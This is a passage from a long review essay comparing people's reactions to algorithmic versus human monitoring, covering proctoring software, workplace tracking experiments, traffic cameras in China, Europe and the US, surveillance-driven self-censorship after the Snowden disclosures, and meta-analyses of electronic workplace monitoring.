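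Probably only a minority of people have these fears. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), the survey of 102 students that Hutchinson and colleagues later repeated, 12% said that monitoring distracted them or caused stress that hurt their performance. Only two people said that the software had accused them of cheating, though students who are never accused can still spend an exam trying to avoid an accusation. In the later survey of 127 people, 68 described a good experience of being monitored and 29 disliked it. One respondent reported being flagged for the noise of a garbage truck and of children in the street.

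Some students also have more reason to worry than others. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study of 357 students on four courses in which the software flagged Black students and those with darker skin significantly more often.

The student who compared herself to a mannequin had already been accused of cheating. The New York Times' *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm* (2022) reports that she was 17 and taking an online biology course at Broward College in Florida when Honorlock flagged her exam. Her professor, whom she had never met, reviewed the video and gave her a zero for frequently looking down before answering. She told the professor and a dean that she looks down to think and fiddles with her hands to jog her memory, but her grade remained a zero.

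She blamed the algorithm, but the software had correctly detected that she looked down. The professor decided what this meant, from a recording that couldn't show whether she was looking at the table, a phone or some notes. People may expect understanding from a human supervisor because they are thinking of a teacher who knows them, but a stranger with a video clip has little more context than the software.

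According to The New York Times, a review of ProctorU's internal data found that people had opened the videos of flagged behaviour only 11% of the time. ProctorU stopped selling a version in which AI flagged videos for professors to review, and its own proctors now examine all suspicious behaviour.

Students have protested and gone to court over exam software. *Court Blocks AI-Assisted Proctoring* describes a 2022 ruling in which a federal judge found that Cleveland State University's use of Honorlock violated students' rights. The case concerned a scan of a student's bedroom, which the judge considered an unreasonable search. The same objection would apply if a human proctor had asked to see the room, so the ruling is weak evidence on whether software misreads students.

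Few studies compare automated supervision directly with human supervision. *Use of a Knowledge-Based Governance Approach* reports a survey in which only 41% of dental students were comfortable with a proctor on Zoom, and only 28% with automated software. That fits Schlund and Zitek's account, but the survey doesn't show why students preferred the human proctor. Much of the other research makes different comparisons. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* describes a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which people scored slightly better on unsupervised tests than on supervised ones (d = 0.20), but it doesn't compare human with automated supervision. *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* describes an admissions test in which both remote and on-site candidates had human proctors and chose where to sit the test.

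Human proctors can be intrusive too. Pluralistic also describes a student who burst into tears because a remote proctor kept moving her cursor, and a transgender student whose proctor demanded that a professor confirm her identity because her photo ID did not match her gender presentation. People are not necessarily good at interpreting what they see, either. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites a test in which people reviewing the recordings caught only one of six students whom the researchers had asked to cheat. That result concerns missed cheating, not false accusations, but it suggests that a person can tell less from a recording than students might hope.

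## Why the experiments disagree

Schlund and Zitek adapted their autonomy questions from Raveendhran and Fast's, so the two teams measured much the same feeling. Yet MBA students comparing job offers expected more autonomy under an algorithm, while students in the Zoom experiments reported less. Nearly all participants in both series lived in the United States, and both teams did their research before chatbots like ChatGPT became popular. Nationality and timing are therefore unlikely to explain the conflict, but the monitoring itself differed in several ways.

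One difference is whether people had a choice. Raveendhran and Fast let some participants choose between an algorithm and a person, or told them that the tracking was optional, while Schlund and Zitek assigned their students a watcher. People may mind an algorithm less if they chose it. But participants in two of Raveendhran and Fast's experiments still preferred the algorithm when they had no choice.

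Most of Raveendhran and Fast's participants also only imagined being monitored, whereas the Zoom students had a watcher in the meeting who told them off. Someone imagining a smart badge may not think of how it could misjudge her. But participants in Schlund and Zitek's call-centre study only imagined the job too, and the algorithm again did worse when the employer used it for evaluation.

### Feedback or evaluation

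Schlund and Zitek suspected that the purpose of the monitoring mattered more. An employee can ignore mistaken feedback from an algorithm, but if the feedback comes from a person, that person has still formed an opinion of her. Using monitoring for feedback instead of evaluation should therefore increase acceptance of algorithmic monitoring more than acceptance of human monitoring.

The call-centre study, with 814 people, tested this by varying the purpose of the analysis as well as whether an algorithm or a person did it. Some participants read that the company would use the analysis of their calls to evaluate them, and others read that the purpose was to give them feedback. When the purpose was evaluation, participants rated their autonomy at 2.49 out of 7 under the algorithm and 2.85 under the person (d = 0.30). When it was feedback, the ratings were 3.18 and 3.03, a difference small enough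 to be due to chance.

Changing the purpose therefore raised the algorithm's score by 0.69 points, while replacing the algorithm with a person made a difference of at most 0.36. The purpose mattered much less when a person did the analysis (0.18 points). Intentions to quit followed a similar pattern, falling from 5.20 to 4.34 under the algorithm when the purpose changed to feedback, and from 4.92 to 4.55 under the person. These figures suggest that an employer who wants staff to feel freer would do better to stop using the algorithm for evaluation than to replace it with a person. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if an employer promises feedback and then uses the results to evaluate staff.

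Even so, all four autonomy ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. Feedback removed the algorithm's disadvantage, but it did not produce a reliable preference for the algorithm like the one Raveendhran and Fast found. Purpose may explain why people sometimes stop minding the algorithm, but not why they would prefer it.

Raveendhran and Fast had already tested the effect of the monitoring's purpose, with a different result. They asked 1,101 employed American adults to imagine training new staff at a retail firm while wearing a badge that recorded their conversations and tone of voice, for analysis by either an algorithm or someone in human resources. The researchers told half the participants that the firm would use the data only for their personal development, and the other half that it would use the data for business and personnel decisions.

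Participants preferred the algorithm in both cases. When the data were only for development, their willingness to accept the badge averaged 3.28 with the algorithm and 2.81 with the person. When the firm would use the data for decisions, the averages were 2.91 and 2.59. This second gap of 0.32 points is a small effect (d of about 0.18). It is slightly smaller than the gap for development, but the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

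This result conflicts with Schlund and Zitek's less than it seems to. Raveendhran and Fast asked whether people wanted the badge, not how free they would feel wearing it. An employee could feel more controlled by an algorithm and still choose it to avoid embarrassment in front of human resources. Everyone in the badge experiment also received personal feedback, so the badge was still a coaching tool even when the firm also used its data for decisions. The researchers told the algorithm group that no humans would view the data, even when the firm would use them for personnel decisions. Participants may have found that reassuring, or may have wondered how a firm could promote someone without anyone looking at the results.

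### How much the person could see

The "human" versions of the tracking relied heavily on software. In the badge experiments, sensors collected the data and a person examined them. In another experiment, the analyst used a computer "to generate insights" from smartwatch data. In both cases, the person was an additional observer of data that a machine had already collected.

An analyst who can't see the reasons for people's behavior may be the worst kind of human watcher. He can think badly of an employee for spending two hours away from her desk, but can't see that she was helping a new colleague. In the Zoom experiments, by contrast, the research assistant could follow the students' discussion. A person reviewing sales calls could hear that the customer was rude. People may prefer a human watcher only if that person can see enough to understand them. This would explain much of the conflict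 between the experiments, but neither team varied how much the human could see.

The smartwatch experiment gives some indirect support. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,003 American adults to imagine working in an airline's call centre that offered an optional tracking programme. Participants expected feedback of about the same quality from the algorithm as from the person, and they thought the algorithm's feedback would be more trustworthy (4.56 against 4.20). They evidently had little fear that the software would misread them. The watch mostly recorded things that machines measure well, such as the number of calls or a person's heart rate, although it also tracked tone of voice and mood.

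That experiment mainly tested whether people object less to a human tracker when the behaviour concerns their job. The watch tracked some participants' calls and calendar, and other participants' health. Participants preferred the algorithm either way (3.81 against 3.30 overall, d of about 0.27), and the type of behaviour did not reliably affect whether they accepted the watch.

They also expected to feel less judged by the algorithm than by the human analyst, by 0.36 points for work behaviour and 0.71 for health. But their average rating for feeling judged or evaluated by the algorithm was still 5.27 out of 7.

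In the experiment with 1,063 adults that included an unmonitored group, Raveendhran and Fast also varied who the human analyst was. Some participants read that the analyst worked in their own company's human resources department. Others read that the analyst worked for the badge manufacturer and had no connection with their company. About the same share of each group liked the situation. Among those who disliked it, intentions to quit averaged 3.96 with the algorithm, 4.29 with the outside analyst and 4.63 with the colleague. Only the difference between the algorithm and the colleague was statistically reliable (d = 0.39).

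This fits the fear of being judged, since a colleague's bad opinion could do more harm than a stranger's. If people had mainly feared being misread, they might have preferred the colleague, who knows the company. But an analyst in human resources may never have met the employee, so the experiment doesn't show how people would feel about a supervisor who knows them well. The researchers also asked only people who already disliked the situation about quitting. Fewer people disliked it under the algorithm, so the three groups who answered may have differed in more than who or what monitored them.

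### Newer tests

The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 vary other things besides who or what does the monitoring, so none of them settles the dispute. The largest, *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge a workplace that was introducing a new safety system. Human supervisors, AI alone or both together did the safety monitoring. According to the study's registration, *Impact of AI-driven Safety Systems on Worker Well-being*, the workplace was a factory and the participants came from a panel designed to represent the Dutch population.

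Participants thought AI would be as effective as human supervisors but less respectful of workers' privacy and dignity. They expected workers to be slightly less satisfied with their jobs under AI alone (by 0.15 standard deviations, a measure comparable to d) and under the combined system (0.12). Purpose may not fully explain reactions to monitoring, since participants objected even when it protected workers. But they may have expected the employer to punish workers whom the safety system caught without a helmet.

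Keeping a human supervisor alongside the AI didn't soften people's reaction to it, although Nikolova had predicted it would because supervisors also offer guidance and company. The loss of human contact therefore can't be the main reason people disliked the AI. Perhaps they saw the combined system as two watchers instead of one.

Students had a similar objection to systems that detect when someone is struggling or losing attention and alert a teacher. *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026) reports that they were neutral to negative about a teacher's help in general, and more negative when AI triggered it. One worried about the "social impact" if classmates could see the teacher coming over each time. Another thought the AI might misinterpret the behaviour of students with ADHD, who would feel embarrassed. Although these systems give feedback rather than evaluate students,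 the feedback isn't private, so the two fears reinforce each other when a machine makes a mistake and other people see the result.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, a test with real money at stake, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures. The researchers told each person, at random, that either ChatGPT or a human graduate would grade the captions. Each caption that ranked in the top 30% earned a $1 bonus. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, against 229) and spent less time on each. Among captions of similar length, theirs were slightly lower in quality.

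In the Zoom experiments, students supposedly monitored by an AI produced less. The caption writers were paid for good work and nobody interrupted them to complain, which may be why they did not hold back. But Almog and colleagues studied how people worked, not how free they felt, so their result doesn't show that the writers preferred the AI grader.

Clearer rules might also narrow the gap. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests being more open about how monitoring works, so that people see the software as replacing human surveillance rather than intensifying it. That is plausible, since a student who knows that looking at the ceiling won't count against her has less reason to stare at the screen. But the suggestion is about how people would feel, and it is based on an experiment that tested whether they cheat.

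The most likely explanation of the original conflict is that people want a machine when they fear embarrassment and can use its feedback privately, but want a person when something depends on the result and that person could understand the circumstances. Other possibilities are that the Zoom students were reacting largely to an unfair reprimand, or that people accept algorithms that make them feel less free. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary the purpose of the monitoring, how much the watcher can see and who receives the results, and ask the same people about both fears.

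### Traffic cameras in three regions

Both teams studied Americans, and people elsewhere may react differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Eyes on the Road*, surveyed people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras. They received 720 responses and analysed 601. Each person rated three systems:

- **Conventional:** human operators watch the footage and report accidents.
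- **AI-enhanced:** AI detects accidents and traffic violations and identifies those involved, and security officers act on what it finds.
- **AI with public shaming:** the system also recognises offenders' faces and displays their photographs, names and ID details on roadside screens.

The conventional system therefore includes people watching the cameras. People in all three regions accepted it about equally, but they disagreed about AI.

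| Average acceptance (1 to 7) | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

Replacing the operators with AI reduced acceptance by a reported d of 0.93 in Europe and 1.13 in the United States, and made no reliable difference in China. Chinese respondents accepted the AI system more than Europeans did (d = 1.04) and more than Americans did (d = 1.30). The gaps were larger for public shaming, at 1.76 with Europeans and 1.58 with Americans. Even in China, people liked shaming slightly less than AI alone (d = 0.28).

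These effect sizes are probably not comparable with those from the workplace experiments. They almost equal the raw differences in points, which implies that ratings typically varied by only about 1 point. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, acceptance ratings varied by about 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues used a statistical model that can separate out how generously each person rates in general. Dividing by the smaller variation that remains would make the effects look larger.

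The descriptions also differed in more than who was watching. The human operators looked for accidents, while the AI also caught people breaking rules and identified them. A driver might object to this enforcement whether a machine or a person did it. A fairer comparison would have had the human operators look for the same violations.

### Trust in the operator

Surveys about facial recognition show a similar contrast between China and Western countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites a 2019 survey in which 67% of people in China accepted facial recognition, compared with about half in the United States and Britain and 38% in Germany. The review also finds that trust in institutions can stand in for trust in AI itself. Someone who knows little about the software may judge it by whether she trusts the government that runs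 it.

The figures for China fit that explanation. *Facial Recognition* (2020), a survey of the same four countries, found that 61% of Chinese respondents trusted their government institutions a lot, compared with 23% in Germany and 10% in both Britain and the United States. Only 13% in China believed that their government had used domestic surveillance negatively in the past, while 41% to 54% did in the other three countries. People in China may also be more cautious about criticising their government in a survey.

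But trust doesn't explain the differences among the other three. Germans trusted their government more than the British or Americans did, yet they were the least accepting of facial recognition. In Britain, 48% had little or no trust in the government, but supporters of surveillance outnumbered opponents by 44% to 24%. Concern about crime may also matter, since more people worried about it in Britain (74%) than in Germany (67%) or China (59%). But it can't explain everything, because Americans were as worried as the British, and more of them opposed surveillance than supported it.

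The traffic survey also counts against a simple explanation based on trust. If Chinese respondents accepted AI cameras mainly because they trusted the government, they should have been more accepting of its human operators too, but they rated those operators almost the same as everyone else did. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in China are more used to AI in daily life, though they did not test this. Trust might also matter more for AI cameras than for human operators, because a government can do more with a system that identifies people.

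### When people prefer each watcher

The table below shows when people tend to prefer an algorithm and when they tend to prefer a person. "Prefer" covers several measures, including how free people felt and how willing they were to accept the monitoring. Most rows rest on one study, and summaries can make the evidence sound broader than it is. For example, *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research on digital workplaces, states that algorithms reduce autonomy more than human watchers do, especially when the purpose is evaluation, but cites only one paper for this.

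| Condition | Preferred watcher | Evidence | Single study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking mainly gives an employee feedback on sensor data | Algorithm | Raveendhran and Fast: badges and smartwatches | No, but one team |
| The employer also uses the sensor data for personnel decisions | Algorithm, slightly | Raveendhran and Fast: retail badges | Yes |
| The human analyst would be a colleague in human resources | Algorithm | Raveendhran and Fast: badges at a consulting firm | Yes |
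| The watcher criticises people's work while they are doing it | Person | Schlund and Zitek: two Zoom experiments | No, but one team |
| The employer evaluates recorded sales calls | Person | Schlund and Zitek: imagined call centre | Yes |
| The employer gives feedback on recorded sales calls | Neither clearly | Schlund and Zitek: imagined call centre | Yes |
| A performer wants expert advice before a competition | Person | The dance-training experiment described earlier | Yes |
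| A factory monitors workers' safety | Person, slightly | Nikolova: Dutch adults | Yes |
| Cameras monitor traffic in Europe or the United States | Person | Wang and colleagues: the AI also identified offenders | Yes |
| Cameras monitor traffic in China | Neither clearly | Wang and colleagues: the AI also identified offenders | Yes |

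## Self-censorship under automated surveillance

Drivers can avoid fines from traffic cameras by obeying traffic laws. It is harder to know how to avoid the attention of a government that monitors what people read and write online, because it may take an interest in things that are legal. A student may choose another essay topic rather than look up "dirty bomb" if she thinks someone is keeping track. Such chilling effects are difficult to study because there is no record of the searches people decide not to make.

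### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

One account treats the chilling effect as deterrence that extends to lawful speech. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) traces this account to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argued in 1978 that people avoid lawful speech because the legal system is risky and uncertain. On this view, a student deciding whether to look something up weighs what she would learn against the chance of getting into trouble and how bad the trouble would be.

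In the other account, people can censor themselves without expecting any punishment. When they feel watched, they keep to what they think is normal or acceptable, and so become more cautious and more alike. Penney draws here on Daniel Solove, another legal scholar, who compared the harm to pollution because it affects a whole society rather than one victim. A third scholar, David Sklansky, calls this account the "stultification thesis" and complains that privacy theorists believe it without much evidence.

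Software that replaces a human analyst has no opinion of the people whose messages it reads, but it can read every message and keep it indefinitely. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, write that digital surveillance has become much more pervasive than the older, physical kind.

If people mainly fear punishment, the software's lack of opinions won't reassure them, and its reach will make them more careful. An analyst who has time for one message in a thousand will probably miss a tasteless joke that a program reading every message would pick up. Once stored, the joke could still cause trouble years later under a less tolerant government. But if the software flags far more messages than anyone can follow up, it may not make punishment more likely.

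If people censor themselves mainly to conform, it matters more that a program has no opinions. Someone with an embarrassing question or an unpopular view should feel freer if she believes that only a program will ever read it. But she may still try to write what she thinks the program will classify as normal, since people in experiments by Goergen and colleagues adapted their self-descriptions to what they thought an AI valued.

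The two accounts therefore predict different results from a fairly simple experiment, in which researchers replace a human reader with a program but keep the chance and severity of punishment the same. If people censor themselves because they fear punishment, they should write the same things as before, but if they do it because they feel pressure to conform, they should hold back less.

### A model of dissent

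Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, express the first account as a mathematical model. It describes a group of people under an authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform. Two numbers describe each person:

- **Desired dissent (δ):** how much dissent she would express if she had nothing to fear, from 0 to 1.
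- **Boldness (β):** how much she values acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment.

Three more describe the authority:

- **Tolerance (τ):** how much dissent it allows, from 0 to 1.
- **Surveillance (ν):** how closely it watches, from 0 to 1.
- **Severity (ψ):** how harshly it punishes.

Each person chooses how much dissent to express, *a*, from zero up to the amount she desires. The authority notices it with probability ν + (1 − ν) × *a*, so it is more likely to notice loud dissent than quiet dissent, unless surveillance is perfect (ν = 1) and it notices everything. It punishes any dissent that it notices and does not tolerate. In the simpler version of the model, the punishment is the same for every offence.

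For example, a woman with a desired dissent of 0.4 and a boldness of 1 might live under an authority that tolerates no dissent and punishes it with a severity of 0.5. Speaking her mind is worth 0.4 to her (her boldness times the dissent she expresses). Her expected punishment is the severity times the chance that the authority notices.

| | Weak surveillance (ν = 0.2) | Strong surveillance (ν = 0.8) |
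|---|---|---|
| Chance that the authority notices | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 |
| Expected punishment | 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 | 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 |
| Value of speaking | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Her best choice | Speak | Stay silent |

Her opinions, her courage and the punishment are the same in both columns. With these numbers, better surveillance alone silences her once ν passes about 0.67. She can't solve the problem by toning down her criticism, because even mild dissent brings the full punishment if the authority notices it.

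When every offence carries the same punishment, only the people with the strongest desire to dissent speak out despite the risk. If the punishment grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, moderate dissenters say what they want because the risk is small, while extreme dissenters tone down what they say.

The main result is that for every population, there is a policy that would silence it completely. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, watches everything and threatens a punishment severe enough to deter even the boldest person. It then never has to punish anyone, so a visitor would see no protests or political prisoners and might conclude that people were content.

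Real authorities rarely start with such a policy, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated one that adjusted its settings slightly each time and kept the changes that left it better off. In one run with 100,000 simulated people, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing so many people was a heavy burden. It then gradually became stricter, and after 5,000 rounds almost nobody dissented. But when the simulated people were bold enough on average and wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never suppressed dissent this fully and ended up tolerating nearly everything.

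The watcher in the model could be a person or a machine, but surveillance costs the authority nothing, which is closer to the truth for software than for thousands of human analysts. The model also omits other differences between them, since it has no stored records that could be used later and the authority never punishes anyone who stays within its limits.

False positives could make the chilling effect stronger or weaker. If most of them are lawful remarks on sensitive subjects, people have an extra reason to avoid those subjects. If they affect everyone at random, staying silent offers less protection, so people have less reason to self-censor.

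### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). One program, PRISM, collected data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. It had been running for years, so researchers could study what happened when the public learned about it. In terms of the model, people suddenly raised their estimate of ν.

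Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received about 81 million views in total from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19% after the disclosures, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

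A simple average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney also used an interrupted time series. This method fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the time of the event. In June 2013, the gap was a drop of about 995,000 views, or more than 30%. Part of this drop came from the article on Hamas, whose views peaked sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising before June 2013 to falling afterward.

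Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by about 15% that month, so the disclosures could account for a fall of about 10 percentage points. Penney compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on other subjects. Views of the sensitive articles dropped by 26%, while views of articles on infrastructure dropped by only 2%. For articles on domestic security agencies, the drop was 19% in one analysis and 7% in another that corrected for similarity between neighbouring months.

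Neither drop for the security agencies was statistically significant, and Penney took this as evidence that the disclosures affected only the sensitive articles. But he fitted separate trends to the two groups, and a significant drop in only one of them does not establish that the two differ. The gap between 26% and 19% is small for such noisy data.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's care but notes that it counted only visits from desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The move to phones could explain some of the long-term decline, but it is less likely to explain a sudden drop in one month, and it should have affected the comparison articles too.

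### A dispute between two experts

The study received a much tougher examination in court, where Penney gave evidence for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. Salzberg (2019), a statistician the Justice Department hired to respond, pointed out in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that 35 of the 48 articles had reached their highest monthly views before May 2013, and that only two peaked in that month. The disclosures could not have caused a decline that started earlier.

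Salzberg's better argument is that Penney's model assumes a single change of trend, in June 2013, and can produce a drop there even if views began to fall at another time. Excluding the Hamas article, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. If the bombing led people to read about terrorism, it would have pushed up the end of the first trend line and exaggerated the drop that followed. Salzberg also added data from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no lasting decline.

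Some of his other criticisms are weaker. One news story can determine when an article's traffic peaks, so the dates of the peaks are weak evidence about whether readers became more cautious in June. He also objected that half the monthly totals fell outside the model's 95% confidence band, but that band shows the uncertainty about the trend line and is not supposed to contain 95% of the monthly totals.

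Penney (2019) replied in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that the articles Salzberg had highlighted, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were unsuitable examples because people in Penney's survey considered them among the least sensitive. Page views of the four most sensitive articles ("improvised explosive device", "dirty bomb", "car bomb" and "ammonium nitrate") rose until June 2013 and then fell. A chilling effect would produce this pattern, but so would interest in bombs surging after the Boston Marathon bombing and fading by the summer.

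According to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, the lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The data are consistent with a modest, immediate chilling effect but offer little evidence of a permanent one.

### Google searches in 11 countries

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from a Homeland Security list, Google's most popular searches and a list of embarrassing subjects. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government, a friend and others.

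After the disclosures, searches for terms more likely than average to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10% compared with other terms. (Penney gives the figure as 5%, apparently from an earlier draft.) The same analysis for June 2012 showed no such fall, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. The result also held when Marthews and Tucker controlled for the amount of news coverage, and when they looked only at the five weeks before and after the disclosures.

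The ratings allow a rough comparison of the two accounts of chilling. In the United States, searches that could cause trouble with the government fell by 3.3 points on Google's 100-point index, while those that could cause trouble with a friend did not reliably change. Americans seem to have worried more about the authorities than about embarrassment, which fits the fear of punishment. In the other ten countries, searches fell for both kinds of term, by 1.9 and 0.5 points. It is hard to explain why news about the NSA would make people there more worried about their friends, unless it reminded them that their searches weren't private from anyone.

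Google reports only the relative popularity of searches, so Marthews and Tucker could not count how many people stopped searching. Some may have switched to a more private search engine. The best known, DuckDuckGo, grew after the disclosures but had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013, too little to account for much of the fall. The "risky" terms were fairly tame. Even the terms on the Homeland Security list, which included "agriculture", averaged only 1.62 out of 5 for how likely they were to get someone in trouble with the government.

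Neither study can show whether people fear being monitored by a machine more than by a person. The NSA collected the data with software, but it also employed analysts who could read them, and nobody asked the people who stopped reading or searching which they had in mind. Neither study had a comparison group that learned of human surveillance instead. Both measured the effect of news about surveillance, so they are weak evidence about people who have lived with it for years.

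### Warnings and imagined threats

Researchers can describe the threat more precisely in surveys and experiments. Penney (2017) asked 1,212 American internet users how they would react to several situations. Of these, 62% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics if they knew the government was monitoring them online. The figure was 75% if they personally received a legal threat over something they had posted, and 39% if the government passed a vaguely worded law against online bullying.

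The large effect of a personal threat fits the fear of punishment. More surprisingly, surveillance with no stated penalty deterred more people than a law with a severe one. Perhaps people thought that nobody would enforce the law, or that it would affect only bullies. The result also fits the conformity account, in which being watched is enough to make people censor themselves. Penney's questions don't distinguish between these explanations, and people don't always predict their own behaviour accurately.

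In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, cited by Marthews and Tucker, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the surveillance disclosures. Writers who felt strongly about surveillance may have been more likely to respond, so the figure could be too high for PEN's members as a whole.

In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the NSA monitors people's online activity, showed them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State, and asked how willing they would be to give their opinion. The reminder discouraged people from expressing views they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered surveillance necessary. This looks more like conformity than an attempt to avoid punishment, since the views were legal and the people who held back generally did not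 object to the surveillance. It also suggests that surveillance can have a chilling effect even on people who accept it.

### Whether it matters who reads

None of these studies told one group that a person would read their words and another that only an algorithm would. No published experiment seems to do this for lawful speech or reading while keeping the chance and severity of punishment the same. The closest evidence comes from the studies of job monitoring and disclosure described earlier. Students came up with fewer ideas under a supposed AI monitor, but they were not avoiding controversial topics. Patients who worried less about an automated interviewer had no reason to think it might report them.

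This gap matters because companies and governments often defend automated monitoring by saying that no human looks at most of the data. That assurance could greatly reduce self-censorship if people are trying to avoid embarrassment, but if they fear punishment, it could have no effect, or even alarm them by drawing attention to how much the software reads.

A useful experiment would have at least four groups discussing a lawful but sensitive subject. One group would have no monitoring, one would have a human reader, one would be monitored by a program whose results nobody sees, and one by a program that passes flagged messages to a person. The last group matters most because many real systems work that way. Researchers would have to measure what people wrote as well as how much, since someone afraid of the software might write just as many words about something safer.

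The evidence on chatbots from 2025 and 2026 doesn't fill the gap. The interviews by Cao and colleagues and the experiment by Alsaad and colleagues both dealt with confiding in chatbots, but neither measured how often people avoided asking a chatbot something because of who might read it. People may have more reason to hold back now that chatbot companies can refer some conversations to the police, but this is only a prediction.

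A company could check whether the share of sensitive questions changed after it announced new monitoring, much as Marthews and Tucker did with searches. It would need to compare the result with users who had not heard the announcement, or with another chatbot whose rules stayed the same. Otherwise, it could mistake the effect of a new model or a large news story for the effect of the announcement.

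### When a fall in activity is the aim

Some monitoring is meant to discourage certain behaviour. Daymude and colleagues use speeding fines as an example of punishment that grows with the offence, and their equations apply equally to speeding drivers and political dissidents. The model predicts who will hold back, but whether their restraint is good depends on what they would otherwise have done.

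If searches for a particular explosive fell from 1,000 a week to 900 after the government announced that it was monitoring them, the missing 100 could have come from people planning attacks, in which case the policy worked, or from chemistry students, in which case it chilled lawful research. The search data would be identical in both cases.

Penney's case that surveillance caused the drop is strongest for articles about bombs, because they are the most likely to worry readers, but those are also the articles where some of the lost readers are most likely to have been dangerous. This is probably a minor problem for the Wikipedia articles, which had millions of views a month, since very few of their readers can have been terrorists. Reading them was also legal for everyone, so if surveillance did cause the drop, nearly all of it was chilling.

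Deterrence is harder to distinguish from self-censorship when the law itself may be unjust. Daymude and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted posts, restricted their accounts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. A government that bans criticism can describe the resulting silence as successful deterrence, so a researcher who knew exactly which posts were illegal would still have to decide whether the law was just.

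A chilling effect may also not show up in total activity, since people can become more cautious but post as often as before. Deterring some people may even encourage others to speak. Penney's survey suggests that a law against online bullying might make women more willing to share things online. If harassers posted less and their targets posted more, the total could stay the same or rise, even if the law's vague wording also scared some people away from legitimate arguments.

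## Effort, honesty and trust in employers

Employers usually buy monitoring software hoping that staff will work harder and break fewer rules. Staff may work harder even if they hate the software, or accept it without changing how they work, so researchers have to measure what people do as well as what they say.

### What electronic monitoring does to work

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies into one estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, many of which were probably also in the 2020 analysis.

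Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. If half the people in a study are monitored, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a d of about 0.2, a small effect. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Correlation with electronic monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
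| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Rule-breaking | No figure | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitoring seems to make people a little more stressed without making them more productive. Ravid and colleagues found a small improvement in people's core tasks (0.11), but it may have disappeared in a later version of the analysis. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that this version covered more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance.

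The results varied with the purpose of the monitoring. In the 2020 version, people did their core tasks better when the monitoring was for safety or record-keeping (0.20), but not when the employer gave no reason for it (−0.05). Stress was higher for every purpose with enough studies to test, although the estimate for safety and record-keeping was too imprecise to rule out no effect. No study of developmental monitoring measured stress.

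That gap matters because participants in Schlund and Zitek's call-centre study minded the algorithm less when it only gave feedback. Siegel and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Monitoring was associated with more stress when the system gave people feedback (0.27), but not when it didn't (−0.02). However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. Monitoring was more stressful in workplaces generally (0.16, against 0.00 in laboratories), probably because more depended on the results, so the feedback itself may not have added to the stress.

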